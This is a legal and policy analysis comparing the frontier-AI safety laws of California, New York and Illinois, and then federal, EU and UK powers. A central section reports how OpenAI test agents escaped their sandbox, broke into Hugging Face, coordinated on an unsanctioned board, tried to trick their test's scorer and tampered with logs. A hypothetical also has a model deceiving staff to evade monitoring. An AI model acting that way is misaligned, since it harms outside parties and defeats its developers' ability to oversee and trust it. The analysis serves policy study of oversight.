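The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Latham & Watkins'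 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and must describe and explain any material deviation. The audit should reveal if the company used a model without safeguards that its framework required. But the auditor may find nothing wrong if the framework lets senior staff accept the risk of an unresolved crossing and they followed the proper procedure.

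The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A finding that it guards a dangerous model's weights badly is an obvious candidate. The state agency and the Attorney General receive the redacted copy too, and may request access only subject to the same redactions, so they may know no more than the public. (Another clause anticipates that they could come to hold unredacted reports, but the Act doesn't require companies to hand them over.)

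The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required third-party assessments and made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The final law includes neither requirement. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties and summarise in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any.

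#### Federal standards and the case for transparency

All three laws allow a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to replace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework. If Cal OES designated a federal standard, a developer could report incidents only to the federal government. New York would still require copies of the incident reports. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

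*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends their general approach of mandating transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", though it acknowledges that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments.

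They disagree about whether the law should do more than require companies to disclose information. The lack of a duty to report crossings is a problem on either view, because it is a gap in disclosure. Someone who agrees with Bailey could support such a duty without supporting any power to stop a model. Ziosi and colleagues, who also favour starting with evidence, want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. That would improve the incident reports, but they would still not cover crossings.

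### A crossing on 1 March 2027

Suppose a large developer has an unreleased model that its staff use in offices in all three states. On Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), the developer concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for cyberattacks and that the safeguards its framework requires do not exist. There has been no theft, injury or deception. The developer sends its internal-use summaries every three months, most recently on 17 February.

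| State | Urgent report | Next regular report | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None. With no incident, the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines (2 and 16 March) do not apply | Internal-use summary to Cal OES by 17 May (day 77) | No. The summary is confidential, and the annual report covers incidents |
| New York | None. The 72-hour deadline (4 March) does not apply | Internal-use summary to the Department of Financial Services by 17 May | Probably not, although the office may include other relevant safety information in its 2028 report |
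| Illinois | None, for the same reason | Internal-use summary to the emergency management agency by 17 May | Not in 2027. A redacted audit might mention it later |

In all three states, officials could go 11 weeks without hearing anything. If the company had told Cal OES that it would report every six months, California might wait until 17 August. It is unclear whether six months is a "reasonable" interval, but Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, whereas New York's office would have to agree to it.

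Officials might learn little from the May summary. The company could report that the model's hacking abilities have grown and that it considers the risk from its own staff's use acceptable. It could leave out the danger of theft, arguing that theft does not result from internal use. By then it might also have built the safeguards, and officials would be reading about a danger that had passed. Or it might have trained a stronger model that the summary does not cover.

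Illinois does not require developers to have a framework until January 2028, and the first audit would come that year at the earliest. If the company had solved the problem during 2027, the auditor might have no reason to mention it. A crossing on 1 March 2028 would be more likely to appear in an audit, though perhaps not until 2029.

Small changes to the facts produce very different duties:

| What happens next | New York and Illinois | California |
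|---|---|---|
| 10 March: the company materially lowers the safeguards its framework requires | Publish the change and a justification by 9 April in New York; no framework duty yet in Illinois | Publish the change and a justification by 9 April |
| 11 March: staff discover that the model has deceived them to evade monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Incident report by 14 March | Incident report by 26 March |
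| 21 March: a thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No incident report | No incident report |
| 15 April: the company learns that the thief used the model to attack a hospital, and a patient died | Incident report by 18 April | Incident report by 30 April |
| 1 June: the company releases the model | Publish a transparency report by that day | Publish a transparency report by that day |

The 24-hour rule would also apply if the attack on the hospital were still endangering patients. Otherwise, New York and Illinois might first receive an incident report 28 days after the theft, and California 40 days after. The company would very likely have called the FBI long before then, but none of the three laws would have required it to.

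An employee who assesses the model's risks could report sooner. If they had reasonable cause on 1 March to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, they could tell the California Attorney General that day, with legal protection against retaliation. The Illinois law would also protect a report made directly to the state's emergency management agency. The RAISE Act would not give this protection to a colleague in the New York office.

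## How California responded to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but Cal OES, the state's emergency office, concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Over the next four months, the governor, the attorney general, a watchdog group and OpenAI tried other responses.

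### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems so it could measure how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The agents found a way onto the open internet and reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test.

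*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings and puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents also spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

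The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for lawmakers, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The day counts below start on 9 July.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July (day 7), and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (day 12). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI halted the tests and deactivated the unreleased model involved. It found no evidence that the agents had reached its own customers' data, or that they had reached Hugging Face's customer data on any broad scale.

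OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity earlier, in May, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Why the state did not count it as a reportable incident

On 10 August (day 32), two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, which they had scheduled before the attack became public. CalMatters published a transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal for SB 53 reports had received any. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, did not give a number but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

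Snow did not discuss the law's definitions. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security breach. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly do not fit:

- **Access to model weights that causes death or injury.** The agents broke into servers, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so it does not matter whether they touched any weights.
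- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the law's routes to catastrophe. But no known estimate of the harm comes near the law's minimum for casualties or damage.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not say whether this was a loss of control in the legal sense. Again, without an injury the answer makes no difference.

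The fourth definition, deception of the developer, is much harder to rule out. It requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). An agent that tampers with logs interferes with the records its developer would use to find out what it did. Even if the agents were only pursuing a better score, they were still trying to deceive OpenAI.

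The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and the deception was a by-product. The most natural reading is that the exclusion doesn't cover by-products, though it would plainly apply if OpenAI had been testing whether agents would falsify their logs. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad. OpenAI could reply that testing hacking with the filters off encourages models to get around any obstacle, including the scorer.

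OpenAI would have a better argument on the last condition. Lindsay told lawmakers that the attack depended on three unusual circumstances, none representative of normal deployment: an improvised channel between test runs, a highly persistent internal model, and reduced safeguards. On that view, the deception showed that the test was badly contained, not that the risk of catastrophe had risen. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers development as well as deployment, so a danger that exists only in the laboratory can still qualify. Snow described the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties.

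The state's conclusion was therefore right on three definitions and debatable on the fourth. Public discussion largely missed this. The Assembly's background paper summarised reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan spoke as if the law required 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although a single injury can be enough under two of the definitions. The investigators published their evidence about the logs on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's answer. No known public record shows Cal OES reconsidering its position afterwards.

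The state might not have learned much from a report in this case. OpenAI must have discovered its role by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 5 August at the latest, two weeks after the company told the public. The law's narrow definitions matter more when nobody discloses an incident voluntarily. Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website, but this became public only in early September. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that incident or those at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, so its conduct could not have counted as a critical safety incident, however much harm it did.

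### What California and others did next

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step | Legal ground | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 32 | Cal OES says the attack was not reportable | SB 53's incident definitions | None |
| 21 August | 43 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | None; a request to change the law | None unless legislators act |
| 14 September | 67 | The Midas Project's complaint is published | SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework | None unless the attorney general sues |
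| 18 September | 71 | News of Governor Newsom's executive order | The governor's authority over state agencies | None directly |
| Probably late September | About 75 | The attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | The attorney general's investigative powers | It must hand over information or contest the demand |
| 16 November | 130 | The attorney general sues | A claim that missing safeguards led to the attack | It must answer in court |
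| 18 November | 132 | The governor recommends new powers | None yet; proposals for future law | None unless they become law |

On the day of the hearing, Governor Gavin Newsom also announced a programme to use AI to find weaknesses in public networks and defend them. The programme may have been able to start so early because it required no power over any developer.

#### OpenAI's proposed amendments

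OpenAI's request surprised people because the company had lobbied against SB 53. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) had encouraged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed up to a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that a year later OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

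This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face whether or not anyone was injured. It would not have covered misbehaviour confined to OpenAI's own network, where the attack began. It also would not cover an unresolved crossing, because the definition depends on what a model does.

OpenAI's request for more regulation may have been partly self-interested. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites Darren Kimura, an executive who doubts that smaller competitors could afford such safeguards as easily as large companies can. OpenAI acknowledged that its own new safeguards were expensive and delayed research. These costs are a reason to examine how the rules would affect smaller developers, but they do not show that the monitoring is unnecessary.

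#### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, relied on SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its own published framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each.

According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since then, including Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that these do not cover loss of control.

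The complaint is strongest if OpenAI never assigned the tiers. If it assigned them privately, the dispute is about what it had to publish. Either way, the maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

An earlier complaint from the same group is closer to a case of a developer crossing a risk threshold without meeting its own safeguards. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had reached the company's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI broke the law even though no incident had occurred. Outsiders could make this allegation because OpenAI had released the model and published information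 about it. They would have had much less evidence if the model had stayed inside the company.

#### The executive order

By 18 September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed two years earlier.

The governor's order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could make sure dangerous models can be shut down. It also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. A governor can direct state agencies like this without waiting for the legislature, but the order did not require OpenAI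 to change how it tested its models.

#### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had more legal options than Cal OES. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks article summarising Politico's reporting, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, none of which depends on SB 53's definition of an incident.

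Bonta had another possible source of leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Most developers have no such agreement with California, so he could not count on having one in the next incident.

The California attorney general's subpoena, reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, was the state's first known step that legally required OpenAI to provide information about the incidents. Earlier requests by others were not legally binding. Members of Congress had demanded key records with little success, according to Mission Local, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar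 demand by a coalition of 15 states.

Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack. Cal OES had already said that no report was due, so any claim under SB 53 would probably have to rest on something other than a failure to report, such as a breach of OpenAI's own framework. A claim under a more general law would not have that difficulty. The court may clarify what safeguards a developer owes to outsiders during testing.

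#### The governor's recommendations

Two days later the governor published the recommendations that his order had called for. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four main changes:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely set for themselves.
- Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment.
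- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The independent testing could matter more than the wider incident reporting when a model crosses a threshold and its developer cannot meet its own safeguards. A tester who examines the model during training may discover the crossing months before anything goes wrong. But officials could count on hearing about it only if the tester or the company had to tell them.

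These are recommendations, and California would need new legislation for powers such as the emergency shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide how hard to push for them.

### How far the case resembles a threshold notice

A promise to report threshold crossings would probably not have given California warning of this attack, because OpenAI had underestimated the model and so had no finding to report. A duty to report failing controls might have worked better. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed it in time. An official who heard this in June could at least have asked why the company was still running such tests with reduced safeguards.

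California also had far more information than a confidential notice would give it. Hugging Face had its own records and published its account before OpenAI did. Reporters and legislators asked questions, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. But the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed or how well it had fixed the problems. An official who received a threshold notice would need to know those things, and might have only the developer's word for them.

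Another benefit of OpenAI's public disclosure was that it prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A secret notice to Cal OES would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed on the warning.

The long gap before the lawsuit is weaker evidence than Snow's testimony of how quickly California could act in an emergency. The attack was over by day 4 and OpenAI had suspended the tests itself, so officials were investigating a past event. According to Snow's testimony, Cal OES was still establishing standard procedures on 10 August to give it clear response options and bring in the right agencies. If a developer had notified the office that day about a dangerous model it could not protect, the office would have had to work out its response while the danger continued.

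## What governments may lawfully do with a notice

If a developer tells an agency that it cannot protect a dangerous model, the agency needs no legal power to accept the notice. But it would need separate powers to demand more information, to order better safeguards, to stop the company from releasing the model, and to stop it from training the model or using it in-house. The power to stop training or in-house use matters most for an unreleased model, and none of the four governments in the table clearly has it.

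The table gives the position in early December 2026, leaving aside powers that depend on a declared emergency.

| Power | California | US federal government | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a notice | Yes; some reports are compulsory | Yes, if the developer volunteers it | Yes; some reports are compulsory | Yes, if the developer volunteers it |
| Demand more | The attorney general can, by subpoena; Cal OES has no express power | No standing power written for AI; investigators and Congress can issue subpoenas | The Commission can, including access to test the model | The AI Security Institute cannot |
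| Order safeguards | No, but the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework | Only indirectly, as a condition of an export licence | Yes, for a model on the EU market | No |
| Stop release | Not under SB 53; perhaps through a court, under a general law | Partly, through export controls, on disputed legal grounds | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model within the EU | No |
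| Stop training or internal use | Not under SB 53; perhaps through a court, under a general law | No clear power, though export controls could exclude foreign staff | No clear power over a model that is not on the EU market | No |

### What California and New York gave up

California and New York both came close to letting a court stop a dangerous model. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and replaced it three months later.

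The California bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), prohibited a developer from using or releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, and comparably grave harms. The bill exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

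Before training began, however, the developer had to protect the model against attackers, including sophisticated and well-resourced ones, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. If a developer had started training a model whose weights it could not protect, a judge could probably have halted the work until the developer fixed the problem. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes what appears to be an earlier draft, which specifically mentioned orders to modify, shut down or delete a model. The later text kept only the general power.

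SB 1047 would also have required developers to tell officials more. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a theft of model weights or a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", even if nobody was hurt. This requirement comes close to covering an unresolved crossing, although a company could argue that a safeguard it never built has not failed.

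New York's original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was shorter and had much the same reach. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and "deploy" included the developer's own use. The bill exempted training, developing and evaluating the model. It did not clearly exempt using the model to build its successor, so the ban might have applied to a company that automated its research with a model it could not control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban first among the differences between New York's bill and SB 53.

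The difference has since disappeared. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended Act removes the ban and, like SB 53, focuses on transparency and reporting.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban where risk is unreasonable | Use and release | None | Use and release | None |
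| Injunctions | Yes | Not provided for | Yes | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Report a theft of weights that hurts nobody | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk | No | Yes, if it demonstrably raises the risk | No |

Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. The penalty required harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, so it would not have applied to every missing safeguard.

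New York's amended law has a filing requirement that resembles a licence, but it gives officials no express ground for rejecting a filing because a model is dangerous. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share of the regulator's costs and filing a disclosure statement, which covers its names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The regulator could use its rulemaking power to extend the reporting duties, but a rule that stopped a training run would probably go beyond the Act.

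The attorneys general can still turn to broader laws. California's Unfair Competition Law and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law let them ask a court to stop unlawful business conduct, and a large developer acts unlawfully if it breaks its own framework. A judge might therefore hold a company to a promise not to use a model until certain safeguards exist. The company would answer that legislators chose fines, not injunctions, for these violations. It's not clear who would win. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far these broader laws extend.

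California's governor can also proclaim a state of emergency when people or property face extreme peril, and can then commandeer private property. Nobody knows whether a dangerous model on a company's servers would qualify. Newsom's November proposal for an emergency shutdown power suggests he did not think the state clearly had such a power.

### Federal laws written for other purposes

Congress has not passed a law that allows an agency to approve or stop a frontier model. Federal officials who received a notice would have to rely on older statutes or on the company's cooperation.

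#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards defence. Under the Act, the government can allocate materials and facilities, collect information about industry, and require companies to fill its orders first.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the power to collect information. It told developers of the largest models to report their training plans, the physical and digital security around training, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. The reporting was about to start in January 2024, according to Boak (2024) in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the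 reports quarterly.

The scheme would have suited an unresolved crossing fairly well, because it applied to models still in training and covered security as well as capabilities. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks it as defunct. A later president could bring the reports back by order, provided Congress has kept in force the relevant parts of the Act, most of which are temporary.

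The Act seems much less likely to let a president stop a training run. A president might try to allocate a developer's data centres to other work, on the ground that national defence required it. But Congress wrote these powers to get things made, and a court might well object to using them to block production.

#### Export controls

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. In June 2026 the government used them to take two frontier models offline.

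On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company disabled both models for all its customers. The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department had not warned Anthropic beforehand.

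Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"), but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's customers receive answers to their questions and never see the weights or the source code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

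The department could reply that access amounts to release, because foreign laboratories copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay's best argument against this is that the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version of an ordinary program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A simpler flaw is that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted the nationals of every foreign country.

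The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. According to Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*, the department later revoked its letter, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The courts may therefore never settle whether the directive was lawful.

The objections are much weaker for an unreleased model. Employees who work directly with the weights receive the technology itself, and the essay accepts that this probably counts as a release. The department could plausibly require a licence before a developer let foreign staff handle the weights or copied them to a data centre abroad, and it could attach security conditions to that licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that deemed exports can also arise when foreign employees use a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools or automated systems. A developer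 with many foreign researchers might have to interrupt its work, but one that could staff the work with citizens and permanent residents could keep training at home without improving the security of the weights.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was better suited to model weights. It contained what Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the first restrictions on exporting them, for models above a compute threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and the Harvard essay treats it as gone, but its formal status is less clear. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew it in March. Even if the restrictions on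 weights remain, they only govern where weights may go, so a developer could comply with them and still train any model it wanted in California.

#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions.

The Act goes further than the export rules in one respect, because the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it is an even weaker basis for the June directive. The Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. A related 2019 emergency order on communications technology targets imports from foreign adversaries, while Fable was an American product going abroad.

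The president's power over foreign transactions is even harder to apply to an unreleased model. An American company that trains a model on American servers for its own staff has not obviously entered into any transaction with a foreigner. A missing safeguard at that company is not a foreign transaction either, though the president could block a sale of the model's weights to a foreign buyer.

#### The orders of 2026

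President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House begins by saying it will not stifle the industry through "overly burdensome regulation". The order is mainly about cybersecurity. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials were to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners received the model.

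The testing is voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, including for developing a model. An official who learned from the tests that a model was dangerous would have no power under the order to delay it.

In practice the administration has had more influence than the order suggests. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not check which models it covered.

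The June letter probably explains part of this influence. A developer that has watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models offline overnight has good reason to agree when officials ask it to hold back one of its own, whatever a court might decide about the letter. This leverage could also work on an unreleased model. But officials can use it only on a company that expects to need their goodwill, and no statute limits what they can request or requires them to request anything.

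On 29 September the president signed another order, alongside an accord with the industry. As described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order aims to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" and gives no agency new power over developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

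### The European Union's power over its market

The EU is the only one of the four with a law that expressly lets officials order safeguards for a frontier model or take it off the market. Its AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

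#### What a developer must tell the AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Notification can come before training ends, because companies plan their computing power in advance. Officials would learn that a very large model was coming, but not that its safeguards were missing.

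Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

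If a thief copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer would therefore have to report the theft to the EU, at least if the Act covers the model, but not to California.

Signatories also give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks and safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that has not signed the Code must still obey the Act, but may show its compliance in some other way.

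#### Whether a developer may go ahead

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model adequately against theft. It has no separate rule for a developer that tries to do this and fails, but the Code does. Its signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first take measures to make the risks acceptable, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the model again.

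On paper this is stricter than Google's framework, which no longer mentions pausing development. But the developer sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. The Code also does not appear to separately require developers to tell the AI Office when an unreleased model fails to meet those criteria. A company could keep its promise by quietly shelving the model, and officials might know only that the model was large.

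#### What the Commission can order

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the model's interface or source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. An official scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by warning the AI Office about a model.

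If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to mitigate that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, far more than California can impose.

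These powers apply to models on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals also exclude models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A company could argue that using a model to automate its research is purely internal. The Commission might answer that the research is essential to the products the company sells in Europe, but that would stretch the wording.

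The Act requires developers to mitigate risks, including those that arise during development, but the Commission's clearest powers apply once the developer brings the model to Europe. If an American company with an unresolved crossing never does so, the Commission probably cannot stop it from training or using the model. Even a full recall would leave the model available to customers outside Europe, although few large developers would readily give up the European market.

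### The United Kingdom's limited powers

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Britain has no law written to control its frontier models. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models and can study them before release if the company agrees. It cannot demand access to a model, compel answers about security, order a safeguard or delay a release. A developer can decline to cooperate, as Anthropic reportedly did with a leading British institute in September. The government promised in 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law is in force.

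Ministers have other powers, which Parliament created for other problems. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or attach conditions to a deal that gives someone control of a company or of sensitive assets, including software. They could use the Act if Google DeepMind sold a dangerous model, but not if it only trained one itself, because that involves no deal. British export controls could restrict sending the model's weights abroad if the technology were on a control list or officials suspected a prohibited end use, such as weapons of mass destruction.

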